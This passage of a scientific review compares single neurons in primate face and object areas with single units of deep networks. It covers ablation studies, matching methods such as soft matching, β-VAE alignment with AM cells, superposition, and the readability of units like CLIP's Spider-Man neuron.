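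On average, identity explained 69% of the variance in a unit's activation, and none of the 512 units was below 65%. With only about six photographs per person, random numbers would give about 16%, so every unit separated people far better than chance. The units were also nearly independent of one another, with 95% of the correlations between pairs smaller than 0.17.

Parde and colleagues then deleted units at random, 50 times for each number of units kept, and measured how well the rest could match photographs of the same person. Their score is the probability that the system rates two photographs of one person as more similar than two photographs of different people, so guessing gives 0.5. If the units are independent, accuracy should fall slowly as units are deleted, and a rough calculation gives the expected amount. After correction for the small number of photographs per person, differences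 between photographs of the same person account for about 37% of a unit's variance. If the units also follow bell curves and the system matches faces by distance, two units should score 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73. The same reasoning gives the other figures in the last column.

| Units kept | Measured score | Expected from independent units |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
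| 4 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The close match suggests that no small group of units is special. Each unit makes a separate, rather noisy measurement that helps to tell people apart, much as each cell in an axis code does. The journal version of the work, *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021), likewise reports that accurate identification needs 3% of the units, or about 16 of the 512.

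Single units carried much less information about gender and viewpoint. Gender explained on average 0.45% of a unit's variance and at most 4.1%, while viewpoint explained on average 0.2% and at most 1.8%. Yet a linear classifier with all 512 units identified gender correctly 91% of the time, and linear regression estimated the head's direction to within about 7 degrees. Recording from one unit at a time would have missed this information. With 32 units, the estimate of direction was no better than chance.

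The theory predicts this for a final layer whose outputs are compared by distance or angle. Parde and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for better axes. Identity information was mostly in the first 150 or so components, gender mainly in components 150 to 200, and viewpoint mainly in those after 200. The similarities between each unit's axis and the components were spread evenly, as they would be for a randomly chosen axis, so every unit mixed identity, gender and viewpoint.

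That is good evidence against claim 4 for gender and viewpoint in this layer. It doesn't exclude a unit that measures an untested feature, such as the length of the nose. Identity isn't a single factor like gender or viewpoint, since thousands of people differ in many ways at once, so a unit can separate people well without having a meaning anyone could put into words.

Each of these units responds strongly to some people and weakly to others, and the weak responses also help to identify a face when combined with the responses of other units. Parde and colleagues therefore warn neuroscientists against describing such a unit as tuned to the people it responds to most strongly. This is close to Chang and Tsao's argument against detectors for particular people, although Parde and colleagues did not test whether the responses were linear in a face space.

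### Units that seem to prefer particular people

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, looked for network units that prefer particular people. They showed a 16-layer VGG network 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, the same kind of test Cao and colleagues used when recording from people with epilepsy. They called a unit identity-selective if its average activation differed reliably between celebrities. Some of these units responded especially strongly to one celebrity, and others to several.

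Classifiers could tell people apart when trained on the identity-selective units, but not when trained on the remaining units. This comparison is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues picked the identity-selective units for their ability to separate these 50 people. But the same units could also separate 50 other celebrities and, less accurately, people in caricatures, cartoons and upside-down photographs. They could barely separate categories of objects.

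Of the units that preferred several people, 24.9% in layer FC6 and 36.5% in layer FC7 preferred people who were neighbours on a map of facial similarity. Each of these units covered about 5% to 6% of the map. Wang and colleagues call this region-based coding and suggest that it lies between coding by axes, which they place in earlier layers, and the names of individuals at the output.

This probably doesn't conflict with an axis code. Wang and colleagues made each layer's map from that layer's own activations. In the full space of those activations, every unit is one of the coordinates, so its response is a linear ramp by construction, as it is for the AlexNet units that Shi and colleagues used as a control. On a t-SNE map, the ramp can look like a patch. A unit that stays near zero until a face is far along its axis will also respond strongly to only a small group of people at one end of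 that axis.

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with principal components and with distances in the full space, and the people that such a unit preferred were still unusually close together. These people therefore share more than a high score on one coordinate. However, this doesn't show that the unit's response would fall again for a more extreme face, as it would if the unit were tuned to a region rather than to the end of an axis. The analysis is more informative for human neurons, because the map then comes from a network and the responses from a brain.

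Wang and colleagues also removed units inside the network, where the loss affects every later layer. They set a random share of units to zero after every convolutional layer and then tested how well a classifier could identify people from each layer. Parde and colleagues had only left output units out of the final comparison.

Removing 10% of the units from every layer reduced accuracy slightly, mainly in the later layers. At 30% to 50%, the early layers were about as accurate as before but the later ones were much less accurate, and at 70% to 90% identification failed. The damage accumulates because each layer loses units and also receives poorer input. Removing 30% of the units from only one layer barely affected later layers, unless it was the first layer.

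Removing all the units selective for one celebrity impaired identification about as much as removing 10% of units at random. Removing all those selective for several had even less effect, and removing both kinds was about as harmful as removing 30% at random. The network could therefore still identify people without these units, which fits better with a population code than with a set of detectors.

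Wang and colleagues found a similarity between network and brain responses at the population level. They recorded from 53 sites in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex and from 667 neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus. In both sets of recordings, pairs of celebrities who were far apart in the responses of the later network layers also tended to be far apart in the neural responses. Two systems can agree on such distances without having any similar units, because rotating the responses changes the individual units but preserves the distances.

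### Architecture and face-like tuning

A unit can also resemble a face cell for reasons that have little to do with faces. Many cells in the anterior lateral patch, AL, respond alike to the left and right profiles of a head but differently to a frontal view. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in networks trained only to recognise objects, where it appeared for chairs and airplanes as well as faces.

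They trace the mirror symmetry to two steps. Training on objects whose left and right halves match leads the convolutional layers to produce a mirrored pattern of activations for a mirrored picture. The next layer then combines activations from all positions, which discards the difference between left and right. In AlexNet, their measure of mirror symmetry for faces was below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in the first layer that combined all positions. An untrained AlexNet showed no such jump.

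The pattern also appeared in VGG-Face and in newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt, but not in ViT, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another much as language models relate words. This is a reason for caution about the older axis results, which Dong and colleagues, Raman and Hosoya, and Parde and colleagues all drew from convolutional networks.

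Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks optimized for face and object recognition*, trained convolutional networks on several combinations of face and object tasks to study why people see faces in everyday things. They compared the networks with magnetic recordings of human brain activity by measuring which pictures produced similar patterns of response in each. This comparison can show which training makes a network's population of units more like a brain's, but not what any single unit measures.

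## Matching single neurons to single network units

The most common way to compare networks with brains is to show the same pictures to an animal and a network, then use linear regression to predict each neuron's responses from the activations of many units. Because each prediction combines many units, this method can't show that any single unit measures the same thing as the neuron.

Suppose a neuron encodes the width of a face, and a network has one unit for width and another for complexion. Regression predicts the neuron perfectly by giving the two units weights of 1 and 0. If we rotate the units' axes by 45 degrees, so that each unit mixes width and complexion, regression still predicts the neuron perfectly, now with weights of 0.71 and −0.71. This is because regression, like a network's next layer, can undo any invertible linear map of the activations. A perfect score therefore shows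 that the network contains the neuron's information in a linear format, but not that any single unit resembles the neuron.

Some versions of regression also penalise large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 both before and after the rotation, so it doesn't distinguish between the two networks either. Lasso regression penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is 1 before the rotation and 1.41 after it, so lasso does favour units that line up with the neuron.

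### What regression can rule out

Regression is still useful for rejecting models, because no weighted sum can supply information that the units lack. Chang and colleagues found that identity-trained networks were insensitive to lighting, which is probably an example of such a lack. A network that names people should give the same name in sunlight and in shade, so its training favours units that respond little to lighting. CORnet-Z, which predicted AM cells better, wasn't trained on faces, so its training gave no such advantage to units that respond little to the lighting on a face.

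Another result fits this explanation. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing* describes a network that learned to recover the 3D shape, texture and lighting that a graphics program had used to draw each face. This network matched primates' responses to faces better than networks trained to identify faces did. Neither result shows that any model's units have the same axes as the cells.

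### Pairing neurons with units

A stricter comparison gives each neuron one unit as its partner and doesn't let two neurons share a partner. For N neurons and N units, the score is the average correlation under the best possible pairing:

score = max over pairings of (1/N) Σ r(neuron i, partner of neuron i)

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of responses. Renumbering the units doesn't change this score, but rotating them does. Suppose one neuron measures width and another measures complexion, and that these features vary independently and by the same amount. Two units that measure the same features score 1. If the units are rotated by 45 degrees, the best pairing scores only 0.71.

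Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, call the version of this method that uses distances instead of correlations one-to-one matching. It needs equal numbers of neurons and units, but a recording may have 150 neurons and a layer 4,000 units. Semi-matching avoids this requirement by pairing each neuron with the unit most like it, even if several neurons share a unit. But a wide layer then scores well against almost anything, because it probably contains a good match for any neuron. Khosla and Williams give an example in which two networks with nothing in common both match a larger third network perfectly.

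Soft matching can divide a neuron or unit among several partners. With two neurons and three units, each neuron has a total share of 1/2 and each unit has a total share of 1/3. The score is the sum of each pair's share multiplied by its correlation. Suppose the neurons measure width and complexion, but the network has two units for width and one for complexion. The width neuron's entire 1/2 goes to the width units. Only 1/3 of the complexion neuron's share fits with the complexion unit, so the other 1/6 goes to a width unit with which its correlation is 0. The score is 1/2 + 1/3, or about 0.83, whereas semi-matching would give 1.

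So a high soft-matching score requires both systems to devote similar proportions of their units to each thing they measure. Tsao's suggestion doesn't require this, since a network could contain an excellent match for every face cell along with thousands of units for other purposes. Khosla and Williams used this measure and found that single-unit tuning in the deep layers of artificial and biological networks is preserved above chance, which is evidence that the axes aren't completely arbitrary.

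### How a β-VAE separates factors

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), Higgins, Chang and colleagues tried to match individual AM cells with individual units of a β-VAE, one of the methods that Locatello and colleagues had tested. The team included Tsao, and many of its members worked at the AI company DeepMind.

A β-VAE has two halves. The encoder reduces a picture to a short list of numbers, and the decoder redraws the picture from that list. The units that hold the list are the latent units. For each picture, the encoder gives every latent unit a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random number drawn from the bell curve with that mean and spread. Training maximises the average of

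log p(x|z) − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the picture and z is the list of latent values. The first term is high when the decoder can redraw the picture accurately. In the second, KL is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It compares the encoder's bell curves for this picture, q, with standard ones that have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, p. Each latent unit adds

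½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

to it. A unit that ignores the picture always has μ = 0 and σ = 1, which costs nothing. A unit with μ = 1 costs about 0.82 if its spread is 0.5 and about 2.31 if its spread is 0.1. Precise information is therefore expensive, and β sets the price. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. At higher values the network stops using many of its latent units and keeps those that improve the picture enough to be worth their cost.

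The penalty can also favour some angles over others, because the encoder adds noise to each unit separately. Suppose an error in width affects the picture nine times as much as an equal error in complexion. Separate units can encode width precisely and complexion roughly. If two units each mix width and complexion equally, both have to be fairly precise, which makes the total penalty larger. In this simple linear case, the network should learn separate units. But if errors in both factors affected the picture equally, the penalty would be the same at every angle. The objective doesn't depend on which factors people find meaningful, so the theorem that unlabelled data can't pick them out still applies. It favours separate units for factors that affect the pixels to different degrees, which may or may not be factors such as age and gender.

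### How well single units matched single cells

The recordings came from the same project as the 2021 model comparison. They captured the responses of 159 AM cells in two monkeys to 2,100 greyscale photographs of people facing the camera, without beards, hats or strong expressions. Higgins and colleagues trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of these photographs, using 40 values of β and ten random starting points for each. They kept the 51 networks that scored best on a measure of disentanglement that needs neither labels nor neural data.

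Higgins and colleagues next predicted each cell's responses from all the latent units by lasso regression, which sets many weights to zero. Their alignment score is high if almost all of a cell's weight falls on one latent unit, and low if the weight is spread evenly over many. To estimate a ceiling, they treated random subsets of the recorded cells as models and scored their alignment with all 159 cells. The subsets scored below the maximum of 1 because several cells often had similar tuning. They found no reliable difference between the β-VAEs and this ceiling.

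The β-VAE scored higher than every alternative, including the shape-and-appearance model, the pictures' principal and independent components, an ordinary VAE, an autoencoder (trained only to reconstruct the picture), VGG-Face, and a small classifier with the same encoder as the β-VAE. A model with random weights that were just as sparse also scored lower, so the result doesn't come merely from having few active units. Disentanglement and alignment correlated at 0.96 across the 400 β-VAEs, and they also correlated among networks with the same β.

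A further control replaced the cells with 159 random mixtures of their responses. This kind of change should have little effect on a regression that can use all the cells' information, but the alignment scores fell nearly to those of the random model. This suggests that the cells' own axes are special. A plain rotation would have been a cleaner test, though, because this control did more than rotate the axes. Every mixture was an average with positive weights, so two mixtures would have had a correlation of about 0.64 even if the original cells had been uncorrelated.

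The alignment score depends on how the weights are distributed, so a cell can score well even if the prediction is poor. Higgins and colleagues therefore also measured explained variance. For about 10% of the cells, one latent unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 dimensions of the shape-and-appearance model.

Some matches this good would occur by chance. If cells' axes pointed in random directions in a space of 12 equally important dimensions, a single dimension would account for more than half of the variance in about 8% of cells. The β-VAE's test was harder, because all its latent units together explained less variance than the 50 dimensions did. But the 10% figure isn't strong evidence by itself, and the case for alignment depends more on the comparison with rival models.

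### Twelve cells and a face

Higgins and colleagues also left 62 faces out of the β-VAE's training and tried to reconstruct them from the cells' responses. They paired each latent unit with the cell that matched it best, estimated the unit's value from that cell alone, and passed the estimates to the decoder. The β-VAE with the best disentanglement score needed 12 cells, while the best ordinary VAE needed 27 and the best autoencoder 30. The β-VAE's estimated latent values were also closer to the real ones than those of any other model.

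Three hundred volunteers ranked the pictures by resemblance to the original, and their rankings showed no significant difference between the β-VAE and the ordinary VAE. So the β-VAE reached about the same quality with fewer than half as many cells. Much of that quality comes from the decoder, which has learned what faces look like and can fill in details that 12 numbers don't specify. The pictures are therefore not evidence that 12 cells contain a complete description of a face.

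The latent units miss part of what the cells respond to. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing* used a similar network to study human brain scans, and found that the network's units didn't seem to represent fine details such as the relative position and size of the eyes or nose. Earlier work had found that monkey face patches do represent such details. Higgins and colleagues attribute the limited number of dimensions in their own networks to the small, imperfectly aligned set of photographs, and found at least twice as many when they used a more suitable set of faces.

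### Six dimensions or one

Chang and Tsao reported in 2017 that a cell in AM or the middle patches varies with about six dimensions of face space on average, while Higgins and colleagues describe a one-to-one match between neurons and latent units. Both findings can be right because the studies used different dimensions. Aging changes both the shape and the surface of a face, so a cell that tracks age would vary with several shape-and-appearance dimensions but with only one latent unit for age.

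However, a change of coordinates can't make every population look one-to-one. If one cell's axis is width plus complexion and another's is complexion minus width, turning the coordinates by 45 degrees makes each cell vary with one dimension instead of two. But a third cell that measures width alone would then vary with two dimensions instead of one. No choice of two coordinates lets all three cells depend on only one each. For most cells in a large population to depend on one coordinate each, their axes have to cluster around a small number of directions.

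The recordings offer some support for clustering, since many cells had tuning similar to that of other cells. But only a small share of cells were explained well by a single latent unit, which suggests that many cells lie between the clusters or depend on dimensions that the β-VAE didn't learn. A different choice of coordinates therefore resolves only part of the conflict with the 2017 result.

Claim 4 also requires the new coordinates to have everyday names. Higgins and colleagues showed 300 people how faces changed as one latent unit varied, and asked them to choose a description from 17 options, such as age, face length or "none of the above". On average, 32% chose the same description for a unit, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% for the least clear unit to 71% for the clearest. Some of the disagreement was between related descriptions, such as eye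 distance and eye size. People can therefore name some units fairly well, but most units have no description that a majority would choose.

### Axes shared by brains and networks

The β-VAE was built to have special axes, so a match between its units and neurons doesn't show whether ordinary networks share axes with brains. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for special axes in convolutional networks and several kinds of brain data. If a system's axes were arbitrary, two individuals could represent the same information with differently rotated axes, and their single units would match no better than randomly rotated ones.

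The conference abstract reports consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different designs and training tasks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense, such as vision. It also reports that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the wiring needed to read them out. It gives no effect sizes, so "consistent" could mean anything from a close match to a weak tendency. Matches in brain scans also need careful interpretation, because each voxel, or measurement point, combines the activity of a great many neurons. Two people may have voxels with similar tuning even if their individual neurons differ.

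Nonlinear functions such as the ReLU could make some axes more useful than others. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether axes affect performance. They trained 180 small convolutional networks to sort photographs into ten categories, while also pushing one layer's activations towards or away from those of a reference network, as measured by soft matching. For every layer they tried, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

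This would be good evidence if the push had changed only the axes, but a soft-matching score also falls when the reference network's information is missing. Pushing a layer away from a network that does the task well could therefore remove useful information and lower accuracy, even if the angle of the axes made no difference. A test that changed only the angle and kept the distances between pictures fixed would separate these explanations.

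### Matches hidden by superposition

Two systems can also represent the same features and still have few matching units. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows how superposition can cause this. When features are uncorrelated and vary equally, a neuron that represents one feature has a correlation of only 1/√3, or about 0.58, with the best available unit if that unit mixes the feature equally with two others. Under the same conditions, a unit that combines features 1 and 2 equally has a correlation of 0.5 with a unit in another network that combines features 2 and 3 equally. Both networks may represent all the features, but pairing their units makes them look only moderately similar.

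To check whether training produces such differences, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks on 64 sparse features, with 8, 16 or 32 hidden units. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights. For the features that both networks represented, almost every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. These networks apply a ReLU to each hidden unit, which singles out the units' axes, but that evidently didn't make the two networks divide the features among their units in the same way.

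They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network to recover the separate features. Matching the recovered features instead of the original units raised the soft-matching score considerably for the networks with 16 and 32 units. The score approached 1 with 32 units, where both networks represented nearly all the features. The score fell for the networks with 8 units, probably because the two networks had kept different features.

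Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs of full-sized image networks, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Sparse autoencoders improved the matches in the deep layers of both and in the transformer's middle layer, but made them worse in the middle layer of ResNet50. The researchers suggest that middle layers may have simpler features with less superposition, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits.

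Replacing a network's units with sparse-autoencoder features also improved predictions of responses in human brain scans, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer in the participant shown, with similar results in the other three. These figures come from linear regression on voxels, so they don't describe one-to-one matches. Rotating the units alone would not have changed the regression's predictions, so the gain must come from the autoencoder's nonlinear step or its larger number of features. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may be building new features rather than uncovering ones the network already had.

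Superposition could therefore explain why neurons and units match poorly, but poor matches still aren't evidence of shared unit axes. If two networks match only after a sparse autoencoder has processed their activations, they share features that neither assigns to single units. The shared axes that Khosla and colleagues report needn't contradict this, because units can match better than chance even when most of what they represent is mixed differently.

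### What a matched pair has in common

A close match shows that a neuron and a unit respond alike to the pictures in the experiment. If the pictures vary enough, it also shows that the two share an axis in the space those pictures cover. It doesn't show that they compute their responses in the same way. For example, unit A in the toy population measures width directly. Another unit could get the same number by subtracting unit C's response from unit B's and dividing by 1.2, and its responses would have a correlation of 1 with unit A's.

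In the β-VAE comparison, some matched cells and units very likely compute differently. Higgins and colleagues counted a cell's spikes from 50 to 350 milliseconds after each picture appeared. A matched cell may have switched axes during that period, as Shi and colleagues found, while the latent unit computes its mean in one pass.

A match also does not show that later stages use the signal. A network unit could match a face cell perfectly even if all its outgoing weights were zero. To test whether a unit or cell matters, an experimenter has to silence or alter it and measure what changes, as Wang and colleagues did when they removed units from their face network.

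Correlations also ignore how strongly a unit responds. Doubling a unit's activations leaves its correlations unchanged but increases the distances between faces that evoke different responses, so perfect matches wouldn't guarantee that two systems represent the same faces as similar (claim 3). Shioya, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of facial features and surface quality in monkey area TE*, compared such distances directly. They recorded from three monkeys while changing the expression, identity and surface of faces, including versions with the skin replaced by a fabric pattern. Some cells responded mainly to expression and others more to the surface, while in the networks the original and fabric faces were much farther apart than different expressions or people were. This was true of convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and networks trained on pictures with altered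 textures. However, the comparison used each network's final layer, which scores 1,000 categories of object, a task that hardly requires distinguishing a grimace from a neutral face.

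## Object recognition networks: shared dimensions and readable units

An experimenter can mark the same 58 landmarks on any two faces, but a teapot and a bicycle have no landmarks in common. To test whether cells or units have axes for objects, researchers first needed a space in which to place the objects. In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, Bao, She and colleagues (2020), working in Tsao's laboratory, took that space from a network.

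### An object space taken from AlexNet

Bao and colleagues ran 1,224 pictures (51 objects in 24 views each) through AlexNet and used principal component analysis to reduce the 4,096 activations of layer fc6 to 50 numbers per picture, which kept 85% of the variance. The first component runs from spiky objects to smooth, stubby ones, and the second runs roughly from animate to inanimate. The second label is uncertain, because when they rebuilt the space from a different set of 1,593 pictures, the second component separated curved shapes from rectilinear ones instead.

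The space helped to explain a puzzle in the monkeys' brains. Bao had passed a weak current into an uncharted part of the inferotemporal cortex during a brain scan and found three connected regions that responded. As Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson* tells it, cells there fired to spiders, helicopters and chairs, which seemed to have nothing in common until Bao noticed their thin protrusions. A simple measure of this is

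aspect ratio = perimeter² / (4π × area)

which is 1 for a circle, 1.27 for a square and 3.85 for a strip ten times as long as it is wide. The cells' responses rose with it.

Bao then noticed the same contrast between spiky objects and faces in one of AlexNet's components. In the plane of the first two components, faces, bodies and spiky objects each occupied one quadrant. The fourth quadrant held stubby inanimate objects such as radios and cups, and nobody knew of a brain region for those. Bao showed monkeys objects from that quadrant and found regions that responded to them. This is good evidence for the map, because the search could easily have found none.

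Each of the four networks has regions at three stages of the pathway, and responses at the later stages depend less on the angle from which the monkey sees the object. Position in the object space also predicted responses better than category did. Bao and colleagues tested this in the body regions by comparing responses to pictures of bodies with responses to pictures of other things that lay equally far towards the body quadrant.

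Single cells' responses rose steadily along one axis of this space, as face cells' responses do in face space. On average, the axis explained 49.1% of the variance in a cell's responses, while the cell's own responses on other trials explained 87.8%. The axis therefore captured about 56% of the variance that a perfect model could have explained, compared with about 79% for the face cells studied in 2017. Bao and colleagues also fitted a model with squared terms, which would let a response rise to a peak and fall again. The squared terms were about 3% of the size of the linear ones, so there was little sign of such a peak within the range of their pictures.

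They decoded objects from 482 cells. For each object they left out, they used a linear decoder trained on the rest to estimate its 50 numbers, then searched a large database of other pictures for the closest match. The paper's abstract says only that the cells could "approximately reconstruct objects", although Caltech Magazine calls the reconstructions accurate. Fifty dimensions may be too few, since Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2014) estimated from recordings that responses to objects in the anterior inferotemporal cortex have about 93.

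The map leaves much of the cortex unexplained. In a later lecture, *The similar object spaces are represented in the primate IT cortex*, Bao said that known regions cover 53%, including regions for colour, depth and scenes. The map may also not apply to humans. *Temporal dynamics provide new insights into the dimensions underlying object space* (Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers, 2024) cites a human brain-scanning experiment that varied the category, animacy and aspect ratio of pictures separately and found no tuning to aspect ratio.

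### What the map leaves open about AlexNet's units

Tsao had suggested using the face-cell method to study networks. Bao and colleagues did the reverse, using a network to supply coordinates for studying the brain. Their result therefore shows that AlexNet's activations contain a good description of objects, but it gives almost no information about what any one of the 4,096 units encodes.

Rotating the axes of fc6's units together would leave each picture's 50 numbers unchanged, apart from arbitrary signs, because the principal components would rotate with them. The map would therefore be the same whether one unit encoded spikiness or thousands of units each encoded a little of it.

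The brain's axes don't line up with the two components either. Body cells prefer things that are animate and spiky, and face cells prefer things that are animate and stubby, so the four clusters lie along the diagonals. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees puts the clusters on the axes, with one axis running from bodies to stubby objects and the other from faces to spiky objects. Bao and colleagues found no clusters beyond the first two components.

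They also chose fc6 because it gave the best decoding from the cells, so some of the agreement results from selection. The choice of network mattered less. Bao reports similar spaces in other trained networks, including ones trained without labels, but none in an untrained network. So the space depends on what a network has learned, but it doesn't seem to require labels.

### Coordinates from odd-one-out choices

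Another way to get coordinates for objects is to ask people which ones go together. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. A public collection of pictures called THINGS covers 1,854 objects, which make 1.06 billion possible triplets. About 12,000 volunteers supplied 4.7 million usable judgements, equal to 0.44% of the possible triplets.

An algorithm then gives each object a short list of numbers that predicts these choices. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the probability that object k is the odd one out is

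P(k) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

where xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ are the lists for the three objects. Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and redness, and an apple is at (2, 1), a loaf of bread at (2, 0) and a fire engine at (0, 2). The similarities are 4 for apple and loaf, 2 for apple and fire engine, and 0 for loaf and fire engine. The fire engine is then the odd one out with a probability of 87%. For someone who gives redness twice the weight, so that all the second numbers double, the apple and the fire engine have a similarity of 8, and the loaf is the odd one out 98% of the time.

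Dot products don't change when the coordinates rotate, so the choices alone can't determine the dimensions. The algorithm therefore also forbids negative numbers and favours lists with many zeros. A turn of 45 degrees one way would put the loaf at (1.41, −1.41), and a turn the other way would give the fire engine a negative number, so the ban on negative numbers rules out both. The readable dimensions therefore depend partly on the rules of the fit. They aren't purely an artefact of those rules, though, since no one can interpret dimensions fitted in the same way to random representations.

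Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied one such method to people and to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify objects. They recorded the activations of its second-to-last layer for 24,102 pictures of the same objects. In each triplet, they treated the two pictures whose activations had the largest dot product as the most similar pair and the third as the odd one out. From 20 million of these simulated choices, the method found 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people.

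Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, such as food, technology, roundness and green. A linear map from the layer's activations predicted every dimension with an R² above 75%, and most with an R² above 85%. This supports claim 1 (linear decoding). But each prediction used the whole layer, so the dimensions are properties of the population of units, and the method gives no reason to expect that any single unit represents food.

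### Where people and networks part

Similarities between objects, as represented by people and by VGG-16, correlated at 0.55, so each set accounts for about 30% of the variance in the other. The best-matched pair of dimensions correlated at 0.80, and the correlations of the other pairs declined gradually. Experts who didn't know which dimensions came from people and which from the network judged that most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, while far more of the network's concerned appearance or a mix of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias toward appearance. The bias was smaller but still present in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

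Even dimensions that seemed to match between people and the network could differ. The network's "animal" dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for cages and wire mesh. The usual ways of explaining a network did not reveal these mistakes. Mahner and colleagues had already checked the dimensions with heat maps of the important parts of each picture and with synthetic pictures generated to score as high as possible, and the results mostly agreed with the labels. They found the mistakes only when they looked for pictures that scored high for people and low for the network, or the other way round.

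Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the odd-one-out question directly to two AI systems from 2023. The team included Le Chang, who worked on the 2017 face study. GPT-3.5 received the names and dictionary-style descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the pictures. Each system judged the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged. The team then fitted 66 dimensions to each set of answers, the same number as in an earlier analysis of people's answers.

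| Source of the choices | New choices predicted correctly | Most that consistency of the answers allows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, from text | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision, from pictures | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| People, from pictures | 64.1% | 67.2% |

Guessing would give 33.3%. Du and colleagues count 38 dimensions as shared by all three, but they required a correlation of only 0.2. At a stricter cut-off of 0.4, there were human counterparts for 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's. The two models divided some categories more finely than people did, with separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, for example. Both lacked the human dimensions for colours such as red and black. This is more informative for Gemini, which had the photographs, than for GPT-3.5, since a dictionary definition seldom gives the colour of the object in a particular photograph.

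*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found a similar pattern for words. Across 4,442 concepts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people closely on matters such as emotion but less well on sensation and movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its additional training on images. These systems are now several generations old, so the missing colours may be due more to how models were trained in 2023 than to language models as such. Still, together with the results for VGG-16, these findings suggest that the coordinates depend heavily on what a network learns from. Networks trained to classify pictures relied too much on appearance to match people, while the text model relied too much on meaning.

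For a closed system like GPT-3.5, dimensions of this kind describe only its answers. Du and colleagues used open models to check how answers relate to activations, and the relation was fairly loose. Similarities computed from the choices of Llama 3.1, a language model, had a correlation of 0.55 with similarities computed from its final activations. For Qwen2-VL, which handles images, the correlation was 0.38. Qwen2-VL's choices also agreed much better with people's (0.70) than its activations did (0.42). Those activations came from the part of the model that processes images, so later layers may explain the difference. Still, distances in that part poorly predict which objects the whole system treats as alike. This counts against claim 3, on distances, if the distances should track judged similarity.

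The human dimensions could still be useful for testing single units, because they are derived from people's choices, independently of the layer being tested. But they don't allow a null-space test, because nobody can change only a teapot's score for "food".

### Can people read single units?

A more direct approach is to show people what a unit responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) did this for units from nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts.) In such experiments, volunteers see pictures that activate a unit strongly, either real photographs or synthetic images, and then judge which of two new pictures activates it more. If they can't do better than chance, they haven't learned from the examples what the unit encodes.

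Larger networks were no easier to read than smaller ones, and training on more pictures didn't help. The newest networks in the test seemed less readable than older ones. As of 2023, there was no sign that units become cleaner as networks get better at their task. The nine networks don't include the vision models of the last few years, so the result is only a baseline for those models.

Low scores also don't refute an axis code, because the pictures that drive a unit most can look nothing alike, as with the sparse face cells and Bao's spiders, helicopters and chairs. Before Bao thought of protrusions, a volunteer looking at those pictures would probably have called the cells unreadable, although their responses formed orderly ramps. This kind of test measures claim 4, that units match factors people can recognise, and only for factors people can spot from a handful of pictures.

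### A unit for Spider-Man

Some units are easy to read. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes units in a version of CLIP that each respond to one subject in quite different forms. The best known, unit 244 of the second-to-last layer, responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, and images of the written word "spider".

Goh and colleagues compared the unit with a neuron from the human brain. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005 that a neuron in a patient's hippocampus fired in response to pictures of the actor Halle Berry, including some of her as Catwoman, as well as to drawings of her and her written name, but not to other famous actors. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* contrasts this with a less abstract unit in an older vision network, Inception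 v1, which responds to photographs of faces in general but hardly at all to drawings of them.

The Spider-Man unit uses a different kind of code from the one Tsao had in mind. It seems to respond to very little besides Spider-Man, whereas a face cell in AM responds to some degree to nearly every face, along an axis that has no everyday name. A network with many units like the Spider-Man one would have a code closer to that of the hippocampus than to that of the face patches, and researchers could learn a lot from its single units.

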